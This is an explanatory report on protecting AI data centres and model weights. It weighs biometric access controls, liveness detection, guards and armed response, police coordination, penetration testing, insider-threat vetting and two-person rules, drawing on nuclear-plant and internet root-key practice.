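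There is much less independent evidence on palm-vein recognition. NIST's primer lists test programmes for faces, fingerprints and irises, but none for veins. *Video-Based Palm-Vein Authentication under Challenging Conditions* (2026) cites earlier work on two of the problems, fakes and people who don't hold their hands as the scanner requires. A buyer would have to rely on the supplier's figures or pay for a trial.

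### Fakes and liveness detection

The false match rate measures how often a system wrongly matches strangers who present their own fingers or faces, so it doesn't show how well the system resists presentation attacks, in which someone shows the sensor a fake or copied trait. Liveness detection defends against these attacks by looking for signs that the trait belongs to a living person who is present. Active systems ask the person to do something, such as turn their head, while passive systems only analyse what the sensor captures.

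The ISO/IEC 30107 standard defines common terms for testing how well biometric systems detect fakes. The attack presentation classification error rate is the share of fakes that a system accepts as genuine, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate is the share of genuine people it treats as fakes. The standard covers how to test and report but does not set a pass mark, so a supplier's claim to have tested to it means little without the two rates.

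Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports on a recent DHS test of 18 face systems. Only one of the 12 passive systems and three of the six active systems met the minimum standard for stopping fakes. The passive system that met it, from Paravision, accepted 1.7 percent of fakes and rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of genuine users. An active system from Idemia accepted 3.3 percent of fakes, rejected 4.8 percent of genuine users and took an average of 23 seconds. Another active system stopped every fake but rejected about 6 percent of genuine users.

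At the worked example's 8,000 crossings a day, the system that stopped every fake would reject people about 480 times, on top of the 80 rejections from matching. Paravision's system would add fewer than 40 rejections. But an attacker who has both the technician's card and a copy of the technician's face that always matches would have a 1.7 percent chance of getting past Paravision's system, 170 times the 0.01 percent chance for an impostor who presents their own face.

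These figures come from a test of remote identity checks, in which people photograph themselves unsupervised. A data centre can fix the camera in place, control the lighting and add an infrared or depth sensor. A guard in the lobby may also notice somebody holding something up to the camera. The test conditions more closely resemble those at an unattended side door.

The main public record of how well detectors spot fake fingerprints is LivDet, a series of competitions that began in 2009. *Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detector Using Global-Local Model* (2024) gives the best overall accuracy in 2015 as 95.5 percent and the best average error in 2017 as 4.56 percent. It also warns that detectors can fail on types of fake that were absent from their training data. Later competitions tested for this. For one of the two scanners in the 2021 edition, detectors were trained on fakes made from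 two materials and tested on fakes made from others, according to the dataset description in *Cascade Forgery Mining Network for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2026). A buyer should ask for results from this kind of test, since an attacker may use a type of fake that the detector was not trained on.

### Getting in without beating the sensor

A better scanner does little if there are easier ways into the site. At the example site, again using invented figures, an impostor with a stolen card might have a 0.01 percent chance of getting past the scanner, but a 1 percent chance of following an employee through the door and a 2 percent chance of talking a guard into opening it.

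#### Enrolment fraud

An impostor who enrols under a false name can use the system like anybody else, and a more accurate scanner will recognise the impostor more reliably. Preventing this depends on identity proofing at enrolment, and automated document checks are not a safe substitute for people. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* describes a test of seven such systems, in which one met the security target, a different one met the usability target, and several were highly ineffective. Those systems work remotely, whereas a data centre can ask a newcomer to bring a passport in person and can read its chip.

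The operator can also check each newcomer against the existing templates to catch anyone already enrolled under another name. At the example's medium threshold, about 7.7 percent of honest newcomers would match somebody by chance, so staff would need time to investigate these matches. Having one person approve an enrolment and another carry it out also prevents a single corrupt or careless administrator from adding a stranger.

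#### Tailgating and security portals

Tailgating means following an authorised person through a door. That person often holds the door open, because doing so is polite and challenging a stranger is awkward. Tailgating works even when the biometric reader has identified the authorised person correctly, because someone else can enter before the door closes.

A security portal, also called a mantrap, is a booth or pair of interlocked doors that admits one verified person at a time. The technician uses her card to open the first door, which must close behind her before the second can open. Weight sensors or overhead cameras check that she is alone, and in many designs the biometric reader is inside the booth so that a companion can't step in after the scan. If the check fails, the inner door stays shut and she has to go back or wait for a guard. Google's circle locks work this way.

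Portals are slow. If 400 people arrive within half an hour and each takes 8 seconds to pass through, the site needs two portals. If each took 23 seconds, the average for Idemia's liveness check, the site would need six. With too few portals, people will queue every morning, and the operator will be strongly tempted to let them in through an adjacent door.

Booths also leave gaps, because server racks don't fit through them and a wheelchair user may need a wider entrance. Safety rules require escape doors to open in an emergency, so a fire alarm can let people bypass the booths for a few minutes. Each of these gaps needs its own guard or alarmed door. Some operators also use software that refuses to let a card in twice without an exit in between, which can reveal that somebody has lent a card or followed a colleague through.

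#### Fallback procedures

Scanners break and employees come to work with bandaged fingers, so every site needs another way to admit people. Usually a guard compares the person with a photograph and opens the door. Grother and colleagues note that people have to judge whether a rejection was caused by a poor scan or an impostor, and that such reviews are known to be error-prone. An impostor can plausibly claim to be one of the 80 employees wrongly rejected that day.

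The fallback should therefore be at least as demanding as the scanner. A guard can call the technician's manager on a number already in the records and ask a second guard to approve the entry. The operator should log these entries separately. If one person uses the fallback every day, the operator should enrol them again or use a different trait.

#### The door controller

The lock opens when the controller sends it a signal, so an attacker who can produce that signal doesn't need to fool the scanner. Similarly, Klare considers injection attacks the biggest threat to identity checks on phones. In these attacks, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds an image straight into the system.

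The operator can put a door's controller on the secure side of the wall and leave only the reader outside. Encrypting the link between the two and authenticating both ends prevents another device from posing as the reader. An alarm on the controller's cover shows when somebody opens it. The server that holds the templates and permissions needs as much protection as anything else in the building, because an intruder who controls it can enrol anyone or erase log entries.

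### What AI companies are known to use

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* says the company now requires fingerprint scans for certain office areas and keeps its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* also mentions security airlocks, which sound like portals. Both articles retell the Financial Times story, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) attributes to several unnamed people close to the company.

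According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI sped up the changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, allegedly trained partly on data from ChatGPT. A fingerprint reader would not have prevented such use of the data, since anyone can collect ChatGPT's answers from outside the building. It would be more useful against someone who walked into a research area to copy an algorithm or plug a device into a computer.

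The fingerprint checks in these accounts are at offices. OpenAI relies heavily on data centres that other companies run, so we can infer little from its office checks about how access to its chips is controlled. Cloud companies have disclosed more about access to data centres. Google uses circle locks, and Microsoft's public description of its data centres includes two-factor authentication with biometrics beyond the entrance. Neither the accounts of OpenAI's checks nor the cloud companies' descriptions give a match threshold, a liveness test result or the number of people who use the fallback each day.

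### The privacy objection

A technician whose card is stolen can get a new one in a few minutes, but she can't get a new fingerprint. A thief who obtains her fingerprint template may be able to reconstruct a usable likeness of the print, and she may use the same finger at her next employer and on her phone. Hackers have also stolen original fingerprint records. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management said they had taken the fingerprints of 5.6 million people from its files.

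Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to tell people in writing what biometric data it is collecting and why, and to get their written agreement first. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

In 2022 a federal jury in Chicago found that the railway company BNSF had broken the law 45,600 times by scanning truck drivers' fingerprints at the gates of its rail yards without proper consent. The drivers were awarded $228 million, but the judge later ordered a new trial on the amount, and the company settled for $75 million.

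In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan could count as a separate violation. Under that ruling, the example site could in theory have owed $8 million a day. The state amended the law in 2024 so that each person can recover damages only once, which reduces the figure to $800,000 in total, or $4 million if the company was reckless.

In the EU, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids the use of biometric data to identify a person unless one of its listed exceptions applies. The company also needs an ordinary lawful basis. Explicit consent is one exception, but employees may not feel free to refuse their employer, which makes their consent doubtful. The United Kingdom kept the same rules after leaving the EU.

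In February 2024, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ordered the leisure centre operator Serco Leisure and associated trusts to stop using face recognition and fingerprint scans to record when staff arrived and left. It also criticised them for not offering employees a clear alternative (ICO, 2024). More than 2,000 people at 38 sites were affected, according to ICO's *Serco Leisure Operating Limited and relevant associated Trusts* (2024). The company had established neither a lawful basis nor a separate condition for handling biometric data, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO's Serco enforcement for biometric data use*.

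Serco replied that the scans made clocking in easier, that staff had received them well and that outside lawyers had said the scans were legal. National Technology News' *ICO orders leisure firm to stop using facial recognition to monitor staff* also quotes the company's complaint that the regulator had known about the scans for years. Serco said the scans began "nearly five years ago", but DLA Piper says they began in May 2017, nearly seven years before the order.

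A data centre operator has a better argument for biometrics than convenience, because a borrowed card could let a stranger into a data hall to reach a model's weights. At a leisure centre that records working hours by card, the worst likely result of a borrowed card is some wages paid in error. The security argument is weaker for a data centre's car park and canteen, and it doesn't justify reusing the door logs to check who came back late from lunch, which is close to what Serco was doing.

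The operator can reduce the harm from a theft by storing each template on its holder's card instead of in a central database. The reader would compare the technician's finger with the template on her card and then discard the scan. Grother and colleagues describe a similar credential, a printed code of about one kilobyte that contains a compressed photograph of the holder's face. A digital signature ties the code to its issuer, and the photograph ties it to the holder. They found that using such small images reduced accuracy very little. A thief would have to steal 800 cards to get 800 faces, but the site could no longer identify people without a card or search for people who enrol twice.

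Employees who object to biometrics still need a way in, and the Serco decision suggests that operators should clearly offer one. This gives an impostor another fallback to try. A card and a PIN would be weaker than the scanner because an employee can give both away. A guard who checks a photograph while the person waits inside a portal comes closer to the scanner's security, but this requires a guard there on every shift.

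## Guards, patrols and police response

Guards do many jobs during a shift as well as checking a rejected employee's photograph, and most don't involve an intruder. They decide whether an alarm is real and are usually the first to reach the scene. They can stop an intruder only as far as their equipment, training and the law allow.

### What guards do during a shift

At the gate, a guard compares each driver's identity document with a list of expected visitors. Deliveries take longer because the guard also has to match the load to an order and look inside the vehicle. US federal regulations (eCFR) require nuclear plants to search at least the cab, engine compartment, undercarriage and cargo area. A data centre can choose how thoroughly to search. If lorries are queuing on the public road outside a campus still under construction, guards will be under pressure to let them in without a proper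 check.

If the cameras don't show what set off an alarm, the control room operator sends a patrol. Nuclear plants need two alarm stations, both staffed at all times and arranged so that one attack can't disable both. Nobody in one station may switch off a sensor or lock unless the operator in the other agrees. A data centre with a second control room could copy that rule fairly cheaply, which would make a bribed or careless operator much less dangerous.

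Guards on patrol look for problems that sensors miss, such as a cut fence or a forced cabinet. Many security companies make guards touch a reader at points along the route, but this doesn't show whether they inspected anything on the way. Guards also escort visitors, such as technicians repairing a chiller, but a guard who doesn't know what a normal repair looks like will notice only crude tampering.

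A guard post staffed around the clock needs 168 hours of work a week. That takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and illness, so a site with six posts needs about 30 guards. When two of them call in sick, the patrol is the easiest post to leave empty, because no one is waiting for a patrol to let them in.

### What guards may lawfully do

Many commercial guards have instructions to "observe and report". They follow an intruder on camera or from a distance and give the police a description, but don't fight. These guards improve detection and may scare off a burglar, but they can do little against a gang willing to use force, like the one that incapacitated the guard in Chicago.

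In the United States, the powers of private guards vary by state. Guards mostly act for the property owner, who can refuse people entry and tell them to leave, and they have the same power of arrest as any private citizen. In California, for example, a private citizen may arrest someone who commits an offence in their presence but must then hand that person over to the authorities without unnecessary delay. Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres, goes further by allowing a registered armed guard from a security company to arrest people for offences committed in the guard's presence on the premises. At federal buildings, contract guards may seize illegal items and detain visitors who refuse to remove prohibited ones, but they leave arrests to federal officers, according to *Federal Protective Service* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office,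 Congress's auditor.

Most states allow deadly force only against a threat of death or serious injury, so an armed guard generally may not shoot a thief who is running away with a drive full of model weights. Texas also allows deadly force to protect property in limited circumstances, including some thefts at night. Even at nuclear plants, guards are trained under the federal rule to use deadly force in self-defence, to defend others or where other law allows it.

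In England and Wales, guards may arrest a person they reasonably suspect of committing an indictable offence, such as burglary or theft, but only if a police officer can't practicably make the arrest and there is a pressing reason, such as stopping the suspect from escaping or damaging property. They may use reasonable force. Trespass on its own is usually not a crime, so a guard who finds somebody wandering in the yard can normally only make them leave. Contract guards need a licence from a government regulator, the Security Industry Authority, while guards employed directly by the site generally don't.

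Private guards in Britain don't carry firearms. Nuclear sites there rely on the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, an armed police force. A British data centre operator who wanted armed protection would therefore have to persuade the government to provide police, whereas an American operator can hire a contractor.

### How contract guards perform

Data centre operators don't publish tests of their guards, so the best public evidence comes from US federal buildings, where the Federal Protective Service (FPS) oversees about 13,000 contract guards. In 27 tests at 14 buildings, investigators from the Government Accountability Office tried to bring in a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife. Guards found the item in 14 of the tests. The investigators didn't choose the buildings at random, but nearly 500 of the FPS's own tests from 2020 to 2023 gave much the same result.

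The guards also found more than 750,000 prohibited items over those four years. Most probably belonged to visitors who had forgotten about them or didn't know the rules, which makes them easier to find than items hidden on purpose. A data centre admits far fewer strangers than a public building and can put everyone through a metal detector, but it still depends on its guards paying the same kind of attention.

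People are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. A guard at a data centre may go years without seeing a real smuggled device. To counter this problem, airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images, and a data centre could send staff through screening with test items.

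Poor records make weak performance hard to fix. The Government Accountability Office found that the Federal Protective Service had attributed more than 80 percent of the cases it reviewed to "human factor", although some written descriptions pointed to faulty equipment or a badly done second search. Training records have been a problem for longer. The Washington Times (2014) reported that auditors had found that 23 percent of the guard files they reviewed lacked documents such as firearms qualifications and drug tests.

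In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security criticised how the Federal Protective Service (FPS), which the department runs, oversees its guards. The department replied that less than 1 percent of visits to guard posts were deficient, according to Government Executive's *Oversight of contract security guards at federal buildings is lacking, OIG says* (2024). That reply doesn't settle much, because a guard can pass a supervisor's visit and still miss a knife in a bag.

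Guard turnover is harder to measure. Trade estimates often put it at 100 percent a year or more, but they rarely explain their method. New guards don't know who belongs on the site, and that knowledge is a large part of what makes an experienced guard useful. Shortages are better documented. Since 2022, a lack of guards has closed 30 US tax assistance centres for a full day and Social Security Administration offices on 510 occasions. A data centre can't close for the day, so it would have to run with a post unstaffed.

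### Robots, drones and video analysis

Technology could fill some of these gaps. Bekisz, the consultant at Guidepost, told Jones that guards have begun using AI to spot threats faster, and that some data centres patrol with drones, autonomous vehicles and wheeled humanoid robots. He gave no detection rates, and independent tests of patrol robots are scarce. New York's police tried one in the Times Square subway station in 2023, accompanied by officers, and withdrew it after a few months. A fenced yard at night is easier for a robot to patrol than a crowded station, so the trial isn't strong evidence against using one at a data centre. But patrol robots mainly provide video, so somebody still has to watch it and go to the scene.

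On a campus several kilometres across, a drone can reach a fence alarm well before a guard in a car and show whether a deer or a person set it off. High winds may ground the drone, and they are also likely to cause the most false alarms by rattling the fence.

Video analysis software is easier to test because every product can run on the same recordings. The British government built a library of footage for this purpose, called i-LIDS, which includes scenes of the "sterile zone" beside a fence, where nobody should be. A buyer should ask for results on footage the supplier hasn't seen, along with the number of false alarms. If a campus has 500 cameras and each gives one false alarm a week, the control room will get about 71 a day. Checking them at two minutes each would take less than two and a half hours, which is probably manageable if the alarms are spread through the day, but not if a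 storm triggers 40 of them at once.

### The nuclear plant as a model

A US nuclear plant must be able to defeat an attack with its own staff. The Code of Federal Regulations requires at least ten armed responders inside the protected area at all times, with no other duties that could interfere with their response. Commercial data centres have no comparable federal obligation.

| | US nuclear power plant | Commercial data centre |
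|---|---|---|
| Who defines the attacker | The federal government | The owner, or sometimes a customer |
| Armed responders | At least ten at all times | The owner's choice |
| Alarm tests | At least every seven days while in use | The owner's choice, or a customer's contract |
| Mock attacks | Every three years, run by the regulator until the end of 2028 | No federal requirement |
| Published results | National totals, with details of weaknesses kept secret | Usually none |

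The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the mock attacks worked in 2025. Inspectors first walked the site and played out attacks on a model of it. Serving special operations troops then helped them write scenarios aimed at its likely weak points. In the live exercise, a mock adversary force tried to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel pool. Both sides used simulated weapons, while a separate shift of guards protected the plant.

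The regulator ran 33 exercises that year, including some at a nuclear fuel facility. It rated 30 effective, two ineffective and one marginal. A marginal rating means the defenders lost some equipment before they stopped the attackers but saved enough to prevent a disaster. Since 2018, the regulator has rated between zero and two exercises a year ineffective.

These results probably show the guards at their best. The plant has to field a second guard force on the day of the exercise, so it can't keep the exercise secret from the guards being tested. The results therefore show little about how alert those guards would be on an ordinary night. Covert tests like those at federal buildings measure alertness much better.

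The nuclear model is changing. In April 2026 the NRC voted to stop running mock attacks after the 2026–2028 cycle and instead observe one exercise that each plant conducts for itself. The NRC will still choose the target, but it will drop labels such as "effective". According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, argued that the labels encouraged both sides to think about winning instead of learning, and that operators would add realism because they know their plants best. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, compares the new exercises to professional wrestling in the group's *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*, and objects that plant managers will have a conflict of interest. Groom may be right about learning, but customers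 and neighbours will get less information about whether the defences work.

A broader proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), followed in June. It would replace many detailed rules with performance goals. The NRC estimates that the package, which also covers drug testing and fuel storage, would save the industry and the regulator about $45 million to $52 million a year. Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) says plants could dismiss their armed responders and rely on local police. According to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the rule removes unnecessary burdens "without compromising security".

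### Should AI sites have armed forces?

Cost is a weak objection to a response team at the largest sites. Keeping ten responders on duty at all times takes about 50 people. FPS spent almost $1.7 billion on its contract guards in 2024, or roughly $130,000 each, so 50 guards would cost $6.5 million a year. A well-trained response team might cost three times as much, or about $20 million a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the $27 billion that Meta's Hyperion campus costs without its chips. The same expense would be hard to justify at a small data centre.

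The main argument for armed responders is that police may not reach a remote campus in time to interrupt an armed gang, but armed contract guards already on site can intervene. The Government Accountability Office credits Federal Protective Service guards with stopping attacks, including an armed attempt to enter the FBI's Cincinnati field office in 2022.

However, a wrecked data hall doesn't spread radiation over the surrounding towns. Much of the loss falls on the owner, which weakens the public case for requiring a private armed force. Force is also not always the fastest way to stop a theft of weights. After a confirmed alarm, an operator could shut down the machines and erase the keys that decrypt the stored weights, possibly within seconds, although this doesn't protect the transformers or the chips.

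Armed staff also create risks every day, even if no attack ever comes. A guard could misjudge a protester climbing the fence or shoot a contractor by mistake, and thousands of construction workers may be on the campus at once. A corrupt guard is also a more dangerous insider if armed. Extra barriers to slow intruders inside the building have none of these drawbacks, so an owner whose local police arrive quickly should probably spend the money on those first. The case for armed responders is much stronger at a remote site that holds the weights of a leading model.

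The defined threat and the mock attacks seem easier for data centres to copy than the armed guards. Even at a site with unarmed guards, an owner could choose an attacker to plan for and hire an outside team to play that attacker. Without a regulator, though, the owner would be assessing its own security, which is what Lyman objects to at nuclear plants.

### When the police are the response force

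Most data centres would rely on whichever police officers the local dispatcher can find to confront an armed intruder. *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, an article on the police news site Police1, points out that the company may have enormous resources while the local force has only a handful of officers available. Those officers may know the site only as a large windowless building.

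Police may not come quickly to an automatic alarm. Well over 90% of burglar alarm calls to US police are false, and some departments, including Salt Lake City's, want someone to confirm a break-in before they send an officer. The control room guard's judgement therefore affects how soon the police set off as well as where they go.

When police arrive, somebody has to let them in. In a leased building this may need two parties, because the landlord's guard may control the front door while the AI company controls the data hall. Guards also need a way to check that the officers are real. In 2007, thieves dressed as police officers talked their way into a Verizon data centre in London, tied up the staff and stole computer equipment. A guard can call the police control room on a number already on file before opening the gate, but the site and the police need to have agreed on this beforehand,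 or the check will delay real officers in an emergency.

The Police1 article argues that developers should consult the police chief or sheriff while planning a site, just as they already consult officials about electricity, water and tax revenue. At that stage it is cheap to add a second entrance or make sure that police radios work inside. Mike Chapman, the sheriff of Loudoun County, Virginia, wants companies and public agencies to agree on common procedures and then test them, for instance by checking whether a dispatcher can reach the right person at 2 a.m. He also wants to rehearse situations in which they disagree. After a break-in, for example, police will want to preserve evidence in a data hall that the company urgently wants to restart.

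US nuclear plants already have to plan for a police response. Regulations in the eCFR require them to keep agreements with police forces where practicable, including estimated response times, and to test the communication link with police every day. Federal rules on nuclear contingency plans, reproduced by FindLaw, call for the plans to identify the main and alternative routes police would use to enter.

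Consultation also carries a risk, because any plan the company shares can leak. The article also suggests that operators help pay for training and equipment. That seems fair when one company creates most of the risk, but the same officers may have to police a protest against the data centre, and residents might reasonably doubt the neutrality of a force the company had equipped. Police1 warns agencies not to treat lawful opposition as a security threat.

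### Physical penetration tests

In a physical penetration test, the operator pays specialists to try to get into its own site. They usually rely on deception and quiet entry, such as posing as contractors or following an employee through a door. They stop when they reach an agreed target or somebody challenges them, then report which barriers held, who noticed them and how long the response took. Such a test is one of the few ways to get measured figures for the response-time calculation and to find out whether guards follow the fallback procedures when a plausible stranger is in a hurry.

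A test in which nobody gets in is weak evidence that a site is secure. If testers fail in all five of their attempts, the true chance of getting in could be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that it was below 5 percent would take 59 failures in a row, even if all the attempts were equally good. A successful entry is more informative, because a single one reveals a weakness.

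Testers also work under limits that criminals ignore. They can't hurt a guard, cut the power to a live data hall or threaten somebody's family, and on a two-week contract they can't spend a year working as a cleaner. A site can therefore pass a test and still be unable to stop an armed gang or a patient insider. It can also pass because the guards were warned, for instance by the security manager, in which case the test measures only how they behave when they expect one.

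Somebody has to know about a break-in test in advance. In September 2019, sheriff's deputies in Iowa arrested two testers from the security company Coalfire inside a county courthouse. The state's court administration had hired them, but the sheriff said it had no authority over a county-owned building. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. The tenant and landlord of a leased data centre could easily have the same dispute, so both should sign the authorisation. A senior police contact should also know the dates, because officers who answer the alarm may be armed and cannot tell a tester from a burglar.

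## Employees, contractors and visitors with permission to enter

Unlike penetration testers, insiders don't have to talk their way in, because the operator has already given them badges and told the guards to expect them. They set off no alarm when they enter, so the barriers give responders no extra time.

Technicians enter an AI data centre to replace failed parts, and engineers from the chip and server vendors come when the technicians can't fix a fault. Electricians, chiller mechanics, fibre contractors, fire inspectors, cleaners and guards also need some access, as do the landlord's staff in a leased building. A growing campus may have thousands of construction workers. Many of these people work for subcontractors, so the operator may have had no contact with whoever checked their backgrounds.

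Few employees, contractors or visitors need to work with a model's weights, but access to the right room can be enough for an attack, as with the false janitors at the London bank. RAND also cites a Yahoo News report that the planners of Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, set up several front companies to get a single mechanic inside. He allegedly plugged a USB device into either the control systems or an engineer's computer.

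### How outsiders recruit insiders

A recruiter usually starts by looking for people with access who are vulnerable or influential. According to RAND, the first approach is often an attractive business or academic proposal, or a flirtation, at a conference or online.

Someone recruiting an insider can lie about who they work for. They might pose as a campaigner for openness to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive, or describe a plan to slow AI down to one who thinks it is advancing too fast. People who would never knowingly help a foreign intelligence service may do so this way. If they report the approach, they can only describe an organisation that doesn't exist. Staff training should therefore focus on unusual requests, whoever makes them.

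A bribe can look like an innocent payment, such as a fee for trying out a new product. A recruiter may also extort an employee by threatening them or their relatives, or by creating grounds for blackmail. In an example from RAND, the recruiter persuades an employee to copy one unimportant file, then reveals that this was a serious offence and demands more. An employer can weaken that threat by letting staff confess a small mistake early without losing their jobs.

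Some states train candidates before they apply. This costs more, but many employers look for similar qualifications, so a state can prepare someone long before it chooses a target. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes such planted employees as difficult to detect. The 20 experts consulted for the study consistently ranked the recruitment and manipulation of people as the most serious type of threat. However, the study was about protecting research ideas, which an employee can give away in conversation, while model weights are too large to pass on that way.

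In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had uploaded confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while he was secretly involved with technology companies in China. They also said a colleague had scanned his badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, so the entry log showed him at work. A fingerprint check at the door would have exposed the false entry, but it would not have stopped the uploads.

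In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former engineers of the chipmaker TSMC. The prosecutors alleged that one had moved to a supplier, Tokyo Electron, and asked the other two, who then still worked at TSMC, for secrets that would help his new employer sell equipment. Few employees would think to report a former colleague who approached them this way.

### Vetting and continuous evaluation

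RAND recommends background checks for all employees from SL3 upwards, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to model weights or other sensitive systems. Vetting before hiring can catch an applicant with a false work history or a conviction for theft. It is much less likely to catch a planted candidate with a genuine degree and a clean record, and it can't catch someone who turns against the company later. Even with screening every six months, an employee who turns soon after one check may have months before the next.

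Colleagues may notice worrying behaviour before an employee is arrested. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that people had done so in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data. A simple way to report concerns is therefore worth having, although it would probably miss more than half of such cases.

Vetting also flags innocent people. Suppose four of a site's 4,000 badge holders intend harm, and a check misses one of them but flags the other three, along with 2 percent of everyone else. It would flag 83 people, 80 of them innocent. Dismissing everyone flagged would be unjust to those 80, so the operator has to investigate each case.

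At SL4, RAND suggests a scheme like the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe closer monitoring, in which a security team compares building-entry logs with travel, unusual meetings and the content of messages. Staff would also have to disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure. These measures could reveal that an adversary had recruited someone after they were hired, but they would also give the employer a great deal of private information that a blackmailer could use.

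### Limits on where and when a badge works

Least access means that a badge opens only the doors its holder needs. Access can also be limited by time, so a technician replacing a part in one hall at 2 p.m. can have a badge that opens that hall only from 1:45 to 4 p.m. These limits stop a cleaner from entering the wrong room or a contractor from returning after the job is over, but they don't stop a technician assigned to repair the machine they want to reach.

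A dishonest technician might also invent a repair. Separation of duties makes that harder by having one person request the work, another approve it and a third carry it out. RAND's benchmarks apply the same idea to software. At SL3, at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and SL4 adds a delay of about 24 hours so that others can see a change and block it. Separation of duties fails if the approver is part of the plot or approves requests without reading them.

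Reviewing entry logs can reveal someone who keeps visiting a hall where they have no work. It won't catch an insider who acts during a normal repair, and it may come too late, because copying the weights can't be undone. Mandatory holidays and job rotation can help expose longer schemes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend both because a temporary replacement may notice something the regular employee has been hiding.

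### Escorts, searches and device bans

Escorts stop visitors from wandering off, but an escort who is an insider threat offers no protection, and one who is watching six people at once doesn't offer much.

Exit searches are meant to catch people carrying out drives, printouts or chips. Guards may inspect bags and clothing or use walk-through detectors. Server parts are easy to find, but a memory card the size of a fingernail can now hold two terabytes, enough for the weights of some large models. A busy guard could easily miss one, so the operator also has to prevent staff from copying weights onto a card.

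At SL4, RAND bans laptops, phones and USB sticks from the area around the weights. The ban stops employees from photographing screens and prevents accidents with infected devices. It doesn't stop anyone from misusing equipment the operator provides, such as the diagnostic laptop a technician needs for repairs. The operator can keep those laptops permanently inside the secure area. RAND expects bans to become harder to enforce as electronics become harder to detect on people.

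### The two-person rule

Under a two-person rule, no one may enter a space or carry out an action alone. At SL5, RAND applies the rule to everyone who interacts with the system, including the most trusted staff. The rule stops a lone insider if the second person is watching and understands what they see. It also protects employees, because a blackmailer gains less from threatening someone who can't act alone.

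Two people who collude can defeat the two-person rule. RAND's SL4 benchmark therefore requires further approval before even a pair can reach the machines that hold the weights. Operators can also assign partners at random, but this mostly delays collusion. If two of 20 authorised people are corrupt, the chance that they are paired on any given shift is 1 in 19. Over 20 shifts, the chance that they are paired at least once is 66 percent.

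The second person can also lose interest. After a few hundred uneventful repairs together, two colleagues will probably trust each other, and one may look at a phone or go for coffee. Long rows of racks can also prevent two people in the same data hall from seeing each other.

### How the internet protects its root key

Most data centre operators keep their access rules secret, but Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), which holds the internet's root key, publishes its rules. The key authenticates the top level of the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of names, so that computers can check that the answers they receive are genuine. PTI operates the key under a contract with ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2022) sets out who may enter the facilities that hold the key.

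The critical equipment must be behind at least four tiers of physical security unless at least two trusted people are watching it. People can reach each tier only through the one before it, and the barriers get harder to force further in. How far someone may go depends on their role.

| Role | May go alone to | May go with a required companion to |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | Tier 3 | Tiers 4 and 5, with the internal witness |
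| System administrator | Tier 3 | Tier 4, with the internal witness |
| Internal witness | Tier 3 | Tiers 4 and 5, with either administrator |
| Safe security controller | Nowhere | Tier 6 |

Even the witness, whose job is to watch the others, can't go past tier 3 alone. People who get into the room still can't use the key unless at least three members of a separate group of seven activate it with their smartcards. Two corrupt administrators would therefore still need other people's help, which makes this a better defence than a two-person rule alone.

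An access manager has to authorise each visit in advance. PTI treats entry without that authorisation as an intrusion, even if the person has a valid badge. It treats a loss of contact between the site and its monitoring system the same way, so an insider can't get around the rule by cutting the connection. The access system also sends its logs to an outside monitoring company, which makes it harder for one employee to erase a visit.

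Visitors must show government identification, sign in and out, and have their bags checked where possible. Staff must question anyone without a visible badge and take them to a guard, the reception desk or their host. Only technical staff may escort visitors into rooms with communications equipment, and they must monitor all work done there.

### What a large AI campus could copy

PTI uses the root key in scheduled ceremonies, usually four times a year, and the rooms at the root-key facilities need only office-grade air conditioning. AI chips, by contrast, run day and night, and some fail every day. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. That is about six hardware-related interruptions a day, and at the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000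 chips would have about 37.

Many of these faults need only a restart. If a third of them needed an hour of work by a technician, sending a second person each time would take about 12 extra hours of labour a day. That is a small expense for a cluster of this size, so the extra labour for hardware repairs is not a good reason to reject a two-person rule. Finding second people who know enough to spot a suspicious repair is harder. An operator could also leave failed servers switched off and fix them in one supervised round each week, which would mean fewer visits but more idle chips.

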